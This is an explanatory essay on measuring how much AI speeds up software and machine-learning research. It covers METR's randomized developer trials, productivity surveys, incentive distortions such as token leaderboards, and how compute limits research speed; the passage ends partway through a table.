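To work out that the invented team's net output doubled, we needed to know what it produced without AI. A real company that has used AI for a year doesn't have that figure. It can look up last year's output, but its staff, projects and supply of chips have changed since then. The easiest substitute is to ask people how long their work would have taken without AI. A better one is an experiment that randomly decides when they may use it. METR has tried both, and in its first experiment people believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

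### Sixteen developers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes that experiment, which ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers did the work, submitted it for the usual review, made any changes the reviewers asked for, and reported how long this took. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin flips, nobody could look more productive with AI by splitting a job into smaller pieces.

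The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The raw averages differed by 34 per cent, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19 per cent figure corrects for this.

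| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before each task | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that takes 20 per cent less time has a speedup of 1.25, and one that takes 19 per cent more has a speedup of 0.84. The developers therefore overestimated their speedup from AI by about 50 per cent, even after using it for many hours.

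The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which is harder to learn from experience because a developer does each task only once and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. Some also told METR that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel quicker than it is.

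Screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to its code.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they presumably used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, the projects were large and old, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge the developers had built up over years. The study was too small to test these causes separately.

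The slowdown result is out of date, because those models were far weaker than today's agents, and even in 2025 the slowdown might not have appeared in small or unfamiliar projects. The misjudgement is harder to dismiss, because people using a better model still can't see how long the work would have taken without it. But the evidence for it comes from only 16 people, and METR knows of no other study that has both measured people's gain from AI in a field experiment and asked them to estimate it.

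### How the comparison group disappeared

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and new developers took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR considers these numbers unreliable. It thinks that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial is only very weak evidence of how much.

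The first problem was recruitment, because a growing share of developers said they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even if they were paid and chose the tasks themselves. The people who expected the most from AI were therefore the least likely to take part.

Developers who took part could still choose which tasks to submit. In METR's surveys, 30 to 50 per cent of them said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take the developer 20.

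Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks. Eight of them take 4 hours each by hand and 3.6 hours with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten would take 72 hours by hand and 32.8 hours with AI, which is 54 per cent less. If the developer submits only the eight 4-hour tasks to the trial, the totals are 32 and 28.8 hours, which is 10 per cent less. The trial then misses more than nine-tenths of the time that AI saves, even though the coin flips are fair and the developer reports every hour honestly.

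The comparison is still fair for the remaining tasks when developers keep some out of the study, but not when they abandon some after the coin flip. If developers give up on hard tasks only when they can't use AI, the tasks they finish by hand will be easier than the ones they finish with AI, which makes AI look less useful than it is. Some of METR's developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none of those tasks.

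METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. If a task took 18 hours longer without AI, the extra work would have earned a developer $2,700 in the first trial and $900 in the second. METR believes that rising expectations of AI did more to drive people away, but that the pay cut probably contributed.

An outside reanalysis fits this account. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6 per cent across the whole sample, but 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the tasks developers kept out of the study were more like these, including them would have raised the average speedup.

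Agents caused a separate problem with timekeeping. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some told METR they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. A developer who finishes two tasks in the same two hours and records two hours for each will appear to have worked for four hours.

METR could bring some people back by paying more, but it still might not get the comparison it wants. *cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an engineer working without AI today is significantly slower than an engineer was before language models. Its example is a task that took 8 hours in 2024 and takes 20 hours without AI now. Suppose the same task takes 5 hours with AI. The speedup is fourfold compared with today's engineers working without AI, but only 1.6-fold compared with engineers in 2024. We need the 1.6-fold figure to measure how much AI has sped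 up research since 2024. The fourfold figure shows how much a company would slow down if it lost its AI tools tomorrow.

### Why speed exceeds value

Even a perfect record of hours saved would not show how much more a person's work is worth, because people change what they do when some tasks take less time. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but does not speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so writes four documents and eight pull requests.

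| What the gain compares | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the old day's work, without and with AI | 8 hours ÷ 6 hours | 1.33 |
| Value of the new day's work and the old day's | √(4 × 8) ÷ √(4 × 4) | 1.41 |
| Time for the new day's work, without and with AI | 12 hours ÷ 8 hours | 1.50 |

The middle row assumes that a day's work is worth the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. But the order of the three numbers doesn't depend on that formula. With AI, the engineer could have done 1.33 times as much of everything as before but chose a different mix, so the new day must be worth at least 1.33 times the old one. Before AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new day's work in eight hours but chose not to, so the old day was worth at least two-thirds of the new one, and the gain can't be more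 than 1.5.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the general result in *Formal Uplift*. Economists have long used this result to measure the cost of living. The result requires that doubling every kind of work doubles the total value, and that people divide their time as well as possible.

The gap between speed and value grows as AI makes particular tasks much faster. Suppose a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one. If the engineer splits the day evenly between documents and pull requests, a day used to produce four documents and 0.8 of a pull request, and now produces four of each. The old day's work would go 1.67 times as fast with AI, and the new day's work would take three times as long without it. The value of a day's work is 2.24 times what it was. If asked how long today's work would have taken by hand, the engineer will say 24 hours, but the engineer would never have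 spent 20 hours on four pull requests.

The extreme case is the "Cadillac task", which people do only because AI has made it quick. METR's example is an academic who spends a tenth of the week making a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week's work, the overall speedup is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9. But if the website is worth only slightly more than the half-day of ordinary work it replaced, AI has barely increased the value of the academic's week.

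Cunningham and Whitfill give a similar example from their own experience. One of them began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Each app would previously have taken months, and he had built almost none, which they treat as evidence that the apps were worth little compared with that effort.

This reasoning sets an upper limit on the value of a new task, but the limit can be high. For Anthropic's 800 fixes, it is four years of an engineer's time, so the fixes could still have been worth several months of that time.

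The same substitution can affect economy-wide estimates. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that Claude raises productivity by about 17 per cent. They reasoned that people regularly use it in about 11 per cent of work (weighted by wages) and that it makes their tasks there five times as fast. METR thinks the estimate is probably too high. A translator who finishes a routine paragraph five times as fast with Claude doesn't necessarily do all their work five times as fast.

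All this assumes that people know which tasks AI speeds up. The developers in the first trial evidently didn't. If they had spent more time on work that AI was slowing down, they could have produced less value while feeling more productive. METR accepts that mistakes like this can change the order of the three numbers.

### What people say when asked about value

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about speed and value separately. The sample included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median answer for speed was a threefold gain. For value, METR asked three versions of the question, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2:

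- How long would it have taken you without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

The answers to the questions about time and fractions differed noticeably, which surprised METR. They should have roughly agreed, since someone who needs two months to match one month's work produces half as much in a month. Respondents seem to have been unsure what they thought, and collecting more data would not fix that.

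Survey respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. The 2025 estimate is close to the forecast by developers in the first trial. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, a speedup of about 1.3, but they were slower with it. The survey covered different people doing different work, so its respondents may have been right about 2025, but the similarity to the developers' forecast is not evidence that they were.

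METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They knew about the first trial, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or their work may offer fewer chances to use AI well.

METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating. A third seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR suspects that this person confused quantity with value. For the other four, METR either doubted the claims or had too little information to judge them.

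Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply. The median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR gives this little weight as evidence of a large gain. It used a language model to estimate the salaries, and employers get much of the benefit of AI at work, so an employee's willingness to pay isn't a good measure of its value.

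### Anthropic's polls of its own staff

METR's respondents at least had little to gain from a high answer, unlike the Facebook managers whose survey scores affected their reviews. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic staff gave a median estimate of a fourfold gain in output, but they work for the company that sells the model.

The poll was a big improvement on the surveys Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which each had fewer than 20 respondents. It also left out projects that people wouldn't have taken on without AI, which should exclude the most obvious Cadillac tasks. But a researcher on an ordinary project can still produce extra charts and dashboards that nobody would have made by hand. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current work would have taken without AI, the comparison that gives the highest number.

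As a rough check, Kwa's formula gives a researcher uplift of 2.8 from the eightfold rise in merged code alone. Anthropic reached that eightfold rise only in the quarter after the poll. For the uplift to be four, AI must also have made researchers twice as productive at everything other than coding. That is possible, but Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals. If some of the merged code is padding, a fourfold uplift is even harder to explain.

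In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. It criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and pointed out that its own research had shown how badly people judge how much AI speeds them up.

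Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and with fewer than 20 respondents, each answer is more than 5 per cent of the total. Even without such a mistake, if none of 19 randomly chosen employees thinks a model can do a certain job, as many as 15 per cent of all employees could still think so (a 95 per cent upper bound).

Yes-or-no survey questions can miss gradual automation. If a survey asks only whether a model could replace a researcher, everyone may answer "no" both when the model does a tenth of the work and when it does two-thirds. METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took into account changes that Anthropic was expected to make, repeats this criticism.

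METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field of research since its release. Anthropic's conclusion was reasonable, but its survey did little to support it.

METR recommends that AI companies ask more people, define the question in terms of value, and survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the staff who do the work. A manager who sees ten people's work might notice that a dashboard made no difference to a project. But managers, like their staff, don't see what the team would have done without AI.

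### Two models and one fixed task

METR considered several ways to make experiments work again. One was to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop developers from keeping particular tasks out of the no-AI group, but even fewer would agree to take part. Another was to give everyone the same task, which would also stop developers from choosing what to submit.

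METR took the fixed-task idea further by dropping the group without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an already trained model further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

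This design avoids most of what went wrong in the second trial. Nobody has to work without AI, so enthusiasts have no reason to stay away. The score is the script's running time, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's impression of how much AI helped.

The experiment measures only a narrow part of research. METR chose the problem and how to score it in advance, while researchers normally have to decide what is worth working on and when a result is good enough. Anthropic's 52-fold result suggests that agents are already good at speeding up code, and a newer model's advantage could be larger or smaller on a task with a vaguer goal. Everyone also has the same task, so the experiment can't detect changes in what people choose to do and therefore can't measure the value of their work.

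The 1.8 measures the saving in people's time to reach a particular result, not how much better the final scripts were. Improvements usually get harder to find as a program gets faster, so people with Fable 5 could have made only a small further gain in their remaining 3.6 hours. Counting only active human time also leaves out the cost of running the models. If Fable 5 did more work unattended or used more computing power, the saving per dollar could be quite different.

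The biggest drawback of comparing only the two models is that it doesn't measure the speedup over working without AI. Suppose people finish this task 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 makes them three times as fast as working by hand, Fable 5 makes them about 5.4 times as fast, but if Opus 4.6 makes no difference, Fable 5 makes them only 1.8 times as fast. METR could estimate the full speedup by comparing each model with an older one, back to no AI, and multiplying the results, but small errors would build up. If four comparisons were each 20 per cent too high, the product would be about twice the true figure.

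## What happens to a measure once people are judged by it?

The developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed even though they had no reason to mislead anyone. Employees whose pay or reputation depends on a number have a reason to misreport their work, and they can also change the work itself to improve the number. Goodhart's law predicts that the number will then become a worse measure, but it doesn't explain how, or how strong a reward has to be before it does more harm than good.

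### Two tasks and one bonus

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from the fact that most jobs combine several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics objected that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills the tests measure and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests leave out.

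The same thing can happen in programming. Suppose an engineer divides an eight-hour day between writing new code, which the company counts, and checking code for errors, which it can't measure. The engineer takes pride in both. The first hour spent on either task is worth $40 to the engineer in satisfaction, the second $30, the third $20, the fourth $10, and any further hours nothing. The day's value to the company is the hours of coding multiplied by the hours of checking, so a day without checking is worth nothing.

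With no bonus, the engineer spends four hours coding and four hours checking. If the company pays a $15 bonus for every hour's worth of new code, a fifth hour of coding is worth $15 to the engineer and a fourth hour of checking is worth $10, so the engineer spends that hour coding instead.

| Bonus per hour of coding | Hours coding | Hours checking | Value of the day | Value if the bonus also brings a ninth hour of work |
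|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 16 | – |
| $15 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| $25 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| $35 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| $45 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the bonus rises, the engineer does up to twice as much of the measured task, and the value of the day's work falls to zero. A small bonus can still be worthwhile, because the engineer may work longer to earn it. At $15, a ninth hour raises the value to 18. At $25 or more, the engineer spends so much less time checking that an extra hour can't make up for it.

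In Holmstrom and Milgrom's own, more extreme version, the worker will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and doesn't mind how the time is divided between tasks, so even a tiny bonus leads them to put all their effort into the measured task. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial clients offer these bonuses more often because they can specify and check the quality of the work, so the builder can't save time by being careless.

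The result depends on the two tasks competing for the worker's time. If doing one makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task can increase both. For example, an engineer who has just written a piece of code may find it easier to check related code, but a long day of coding still leaves less time for checking.

### Measuring to learn and measuring to motivate

Austin (1996), in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, adds the customer to this kind of model. Code Arcana's *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (2018) explains that the customer wants a particular mix of tasks, and a reward system is dysfunctional if it leads the worker away from that mix. The $25 bonus is dysfunctional, since it raises hours of coding by half but lowers the value of an eight-hour day by a quarter.

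Austin also gives more weight to people's wish to do good work. Workers who know what the customer needs tend to choose a sensible mix without a bonus. Code Arcana concludes that companies should tell engineers directly what customers want, instead of leaving that knowledge to product managers.

Austin distinguishes two purposes of measurement. Informational measurement is for learning how work is going, and ideally doesn't affect anyone's behaviour. Motivational measurement is meant to change behaviour. The same figure can serve either purpose. For example, a figure showing that a software project is late is informational if a manager uses it to decide to add more people, but motivational if the manager uses it to decide who gets a raise.

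Beck and Orosz suggest that engineers who want to improve try to merge one pull request every day for a week, which teaches them to work in small steps. But they think it would be a disaster if a manager judged the engineers by how often they merged. An engineer who learned a new programming language to help another team would merge less often for a while and look worse, despite doing something useful.

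Austin argues that workers won't believe a manager's promise to use a figure only for learning unless they have unusual trust in their managers, because the people who design a measurement system usually can't control how others use it later. Workers therefore prepare to be judged, and the figure becomes less informative even if the manager keeps the promise. Advocates of measurement often compare a company's metrics to cockpit instruments. Austin replies that for the comparison to hold, the plane would need gremlins who work the wing flaps and the fuel supply, fear that the pilot will replace them, and control what the instruments show.

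### Rankings for using AI

After Uber introduced its dashboard, some engineers submitted far more code changes. Beck and Orosz report that the number of lines did not change drastically, so these engineers had apparently just split their work into smaller pieces. Story points, the units many teams use to estimate the size of a task, are even easier to inflate, because the team that has to meet the target also makes the estimates.

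In 2026, several companies measured their employees' AI use by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of a word. Amazon set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI each week and began tracking tokens on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which draws on *Financial Times* reporting. Some employees then had agents do unnecessary work to raise their totals.

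Amazon had told staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that several employees worried managers were watching the counts anyway. This is the reaction Austin predicted, although the evidence comes from a few anonymous employees and doesn't show how many people inflated their totals. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon shut down one leaderboard, the employee-built KiroRank, on May 29. Amazon said KiroRank was a test version that only some employees used, and that the company discourages using tokens to measure productivity.

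Amazon's position had become less clear by October. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) told engineers that outcomes matter more than which tools they use. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the same memo calls token and line counts "deeply flawed" measures of productivity. But the memo also describes Amazon's AI adoption metrics as correlating well with "the outputs that matter", and approves of employees using them, with care, when thinking about their careers. This lends some support to the employees who doubted in May that the counts would stay separate from their career prospects.

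The correlation may be real, because productive engineers probably give agents a lot of work. But it will weaken if people run agents just to raise the count. The memo's advice to managers is better. It suggests checking whether the heaviest users' output has risen accordingly, and asking the lightest users why AI doesn't help them. Amazon wants engineers to report such cases, which a ranking would discourage.

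An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which ranked about 85,000 workers. Roytburg reports that it recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 24 million per worker per day. Much of this was presumably text that agents read, often more than once, so the total is a poor measure of what people produced. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, defended heavy use, saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. That is one manager's estimate for one exceptional engineer, and other engineers might not become more productive by spending as much.

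Rewarding AI use may make sense for a short time. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, warned that people who are told to use more of a resource will do so, but also said that most people won't try something new without an incentive. A weekly target like Amazon's does limited damage, since someone who dislikes AI can meet it with a single question, but a ranking by tokens has no upper limit, so two competitive engineers can keep using more tokens to outrank each other at the company's expense.

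Employers soon noticed the expense. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T had begun capping employees' AI use by June. In July, *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (ABC News, 2026) described costs rising without a similar rise in productivity, and a consultant at Bain said her clients' token costs were doubling almost every other month. The same trend had raised revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI.

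### When the measured task becomes cheap

Anthropic says that its engineers write more code because they use AI, not because the company rewards them for it. If so, they are in the top row of the table, with no bonus that would give them a reason to check less. But their line count can still rise. Suppose an agent raises the output of the engineer in the example from 50 lines an hour to 150. With four hours of coding and four hours of checking, the engineer's daily count rises from 200 lines to 600, including any padding.

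AI also makes a company's existing rewards stronger. If a company pays 30 cents per line, an engineer who writes 50 lines an hour earns a bonus of $15 an hour. If AI raises the engineer's output to 150 lines an hour, the bonus rises to $45, and the engineer stops checking altogether. A reward that did little harm before AI can therefore become very harmful without anyone changing it. The same applies to informal rewards that a company may never have decided to give, such as praise for engineers who visibly merge a lot of code.

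OpenAI's figure for agent-workdays is more like Amazon's token counts than like lines of code, because it measures how much the agents run. No report suggests that OpenAI's researchers run agents on pointless tasks. But employees don't pay for the agents, so they have little reason to stop one that is achieving nothing.

### A company judged by its own figures

Austin gives two explanations for why organisations keep using measures that cause dysfunction. In the innocent one, managers mistakenly believe they are measuring everything important. That explanation is hard to believe once managers have seen similar measures fail several times. In the cynical one, managers are judged too, and they also exploit the system.

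An AI company has reasons to both overstate and understate how much AI speeds up its research. A high figure attracts investors, customers and staff. A low figure keeps the company below a safety threshold, such as Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in the rate of progress, and so postpones the extra work required above it. Readers can guess the direction of the bias in most self-reported figures, such as a salesperson's forecast, which is probably too high. To guess it for research acceleration, they would first have to know whom the company was trying to persuade.

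A company can satisfy both audiences without falsifying anything by giving them different quantities. In February 2026, Anthropic used a small staff survey to argue that its models posed very little risk from automating research. In June, it published the eightfold rise in merged code as evidence that AI was speeding up its work. These claims are compatible because they concern different models and questions, but Anthropic supported each with a weak measure that favoured the point it was making.

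Anthropic's later decision to declare the threshold met is some evidence that it wasn't trying to keep its figure low, but only weak evidence, because it told prospective investors, who may have welcomed the news, and because its policy doesn't require it to stop at the threshold. The company would be more tempted to report a low figure if crossing the threshold meant a long delay. This follows from the social scientist Donald Campbell's principle, quoted by Austin, that an indicator comes under more pressure the more people use it to make decisions. A law with serious consequences for fast-moving companies would therefore make their own figures less reliable, unless somebody else checked them.

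### What can limit the damage?

One remedy is to rotate measures, so that people don't have time to learn how to inflate them. If the company in the example could also measure checking, it could wait until the end of each month to reveal which task had earned the $15 bonus. An hour of either task would then be worth an extra $7.50 on average, and the engineer would keep dividing the day equally. But this works only for tasks the company can measure, and the problem in the example arose because it couldn't measure checking.

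There is little evidence that rotating measures helps. Beck recalls that Facebook's surveys were useful for about two years before their scores spread into performance reviews, which suggests that replacing a measure early might help. But rotation has serious drawbacks for measuring research acceleration. It breaks the data series needed to compare 2026 with 2024, and it gives a company an excuse to drop a measure that has started to look bad.

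The evidence for auditing is better. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers rarely pay by the piece, and that those that do often monitor quality carefully. In software, the maintainers who reviewed AI patches for METR would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests. Human reviewers can therefore find problems that an automatic measure misses.

An audit can also take fairly little work. Anthropic was merging more than 30,000 changes a day by September. Reviewers could spend half an hour on each of 100 changes chosen at random from one day. In 50 hours of work, they could estimate the share that did nothing useful to within about ten percentage points. This would help correct the company's total, but it would do little to deter an individual, whose chance of having a given change reviewed would be about 1 in 300. The reviewers would also need to have no stake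 in the result.

Companies can also divide jobs differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another, and offer stronger rewards only to the first. An engineer whose only job is making a training program run faster could earn a bonus for meeting a running-time target, as long as the program still passed the same correctness checks. A colleague who decides which experiments to run would get a fixed salary. The bonus then couldn't draw time away from choosing experiments, although it might still discourage the engineer from helping the colleague.

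Keeping measurement separate from reward has a mixed record. Uber's dashboard caused little trouble after its first year, but Amazon's assurance about performance reviews did not stop some employees from inflating their token counts. This may be because Amazon had also set a target and its leaderboards showed everyone's rank. A company can make such a promise more believable by storing figures only for large groups, so that managers can't look up individuals later. This doesn't protect the figures a company publishes about itself, because investors and regulators use them to judge the company.

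## How does machine learning research differ from software delivery?

A software team succeeds when it delivers a program that works, while a research group succeeds when it learns something, even from an idea that fails. Most productivity measures come from software teams, and research differs from software delivery in several ways that make it harder to measure and one that makes it easier.

### What a failed idea is worth

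Counting finished work undervalues a disappointing test of a filter for near-duplicate web pages, which can still save colleagues from repeating it. It also overvalues a finished training tool that may never improve a model.

Counting failed ideas as output wouldn't solve this, because their value depends on how well the researcher tested them. Two training runs of the same model end with slightly different results, partly because each starts from a different random seed, a number that determines settings such as the model's initial weights. Suppose an idea lowers a model's final error by 0.002, and the standard deviation between runs is about the same size. If a researcher compares one run with the idea to one run without it, the idea has a 24 per cent chance of looking useless or harmful. With eight runs of each, the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

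Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes how AI agents handled this problem in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The company, which trains AI models, ran 153 attempts with 18 different models. Most of the models found similar ideas, but the weaker ones dropped whole families of ideas after a single run or treated a crash caused by their own bug as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 lost a technique twice this way. The stronger models tested borderline ideas on three seeds and retested rejected ideas after changing other parts of the program. One of these retests gave Claude Opus 5 a new record.

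A rework measure borrowed from software would count those repeats as waste. The number of experiments doesn't explain the results, since Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 led even when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments. This difference makes research harder to measure, because two groups can each report 20 failed ideas even though one of them may have learned almost nothing.

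### One project in ten

In research, a few results can be worth more than all the others combined. Suppose a group runs ten projects a year, and we value each by how much it saves on the company's next large training run. AI helps with nine small, well-defined projects. On the tenth, the researchers trust an agent's hasty negative result and give up on half of a very good idea.

| | Value without AI | Value with AI | Ratio |
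|---|---|---|---|
| Each of nine small projects | $1 million | $2 million | 2 |
| One large project | $91 million | $45.5 million | 0.5 |
| Average of the ten ratios | – | – | 1.85 |
| All ten projects together | $100 million | $63.5 million | 0.64 |

The projects gain 85 per cent on average, but their total value falls by 36 per cent. If each project had been worth $10 million, the same ratios would have raised the total from $100 million to $185 million, matching the average gain. The average can also understate the gain in total value. If AI had doubled the value of the large project and done nothing for the other nine, the average gain would have been only 10 per cent, while the total would have risen by 91 per cent.

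Sampling doesn't help much. A reviewer who examines three of the ten projects at random will miss the large one 70 per cent of the time. A survey of the project leaders would give a median gain of twofold. Weighting the projects by value would fix the problem, but nobody knows at the start of the year which project will be the large one.

Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, is a real example of a large result. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026), it cut the training time in the nanoGPT speedrun by 21 per cent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Software delivery also has large results, such as the configuration change that saved $2 million a year. But a team that delivers ten features its customers asked for can usually expect some value from most of them, so averages are safer to use for software delivery.

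### Chips as well as people

A research group's output depends on its chips as well as its people, while a software team's depends mostly on its people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that two equally able researchers with unequal computing budgets will produce unequal work, and that others will attribute the difference to the researchers themselves. A company can similarly mistakenly credit AI with progress that came from buying chips.

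Ryan Greenblatt has suggested a rough rule for separating the two, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

research speed = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute for experiments)^0.45.

The exponents add up to 1, so if researchers become twice as productive and also get twice the compute, research goes twice as fast. If compute stays the same, the compute term is 1. Kwa applies the rule to the 2.83-fold uplift implied by Anthropic's merged code, which gives a research speedup of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. Doubling research speed would require an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

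The exponents are an informed guess, and Greenblatt also finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order. The rule covers only research on better methods, which Greenblatt thinks accounts for about two-thirds of AI progress. The remaining third comes from larger training runs, which don't speed up just because researchers do. The speed of overall progress is therefore two-thirds of the research speed plus one-third.

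| Exponent on labour | Research speed at 2.83× uplift | Overall progress at 2.83× uplift | Uplift that doubles research speed | Uplift that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.77 | 1.51 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.07 | 1.71 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's threshold concerns the rate of progress in overall capabilities, so if Greenblatt is right about the remaining third, 5.3 is a better figure to compare with it than the 3.5 Kwa uses. Other estimates of the required uplift are higher. Greenblatt reports that the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a research group, implies an uplift of about 8. Anthropic said in April that it would need roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be about 40 if it meant its staff's fourfold estimate. Greenblatt's formula would agree with that only if the exponent on labour were about 0.25.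 Greenblatt suspects that the survey answers may not correspond to any precise idea of uplift, in which case it makes little sense to put them into a formula.

Growth in compute matters as much as the exponents. Kwa says compute is tripling every year. Under the rule, this would make research 3^0.45, or about 1.64, times as fast even if AI gave researchers no help. Combined with an uplift of 2.83, it makes research 2.9 times as fast. A company that compared the two years and credited AI with the whole increase would overstate AI's contribution by about 64 per cent. These figures describe research effort, and progress may speed up less than effort because good ideas get harder to find.

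### Can better researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Greenblatt's rule is another Cobb-Douglas function, so it assumes that labour and compute have an elasticity of substitution of 1. If they replace each other more easily than that, a company with very productive researchers can manage without many more chips; otherwise, the extra researchers' ideas have to wait to be tested.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests that the two are good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58. But the largest models also grew so much that the cost of an experiment near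 their scale rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was about zero, which means that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much compute most of the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that every company could run the same number of large experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

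To see how much the dispute matters, we can keep Greenblatt's weights but vary the elasticity *σ*. With compute fixed and *U* as researcher uplift, research speed is

[0.55 × *U*^*ρ* + 0.45]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

| Elasticity (*σ*) | Research speed at 2.83× uplift | Research speed at 40× uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
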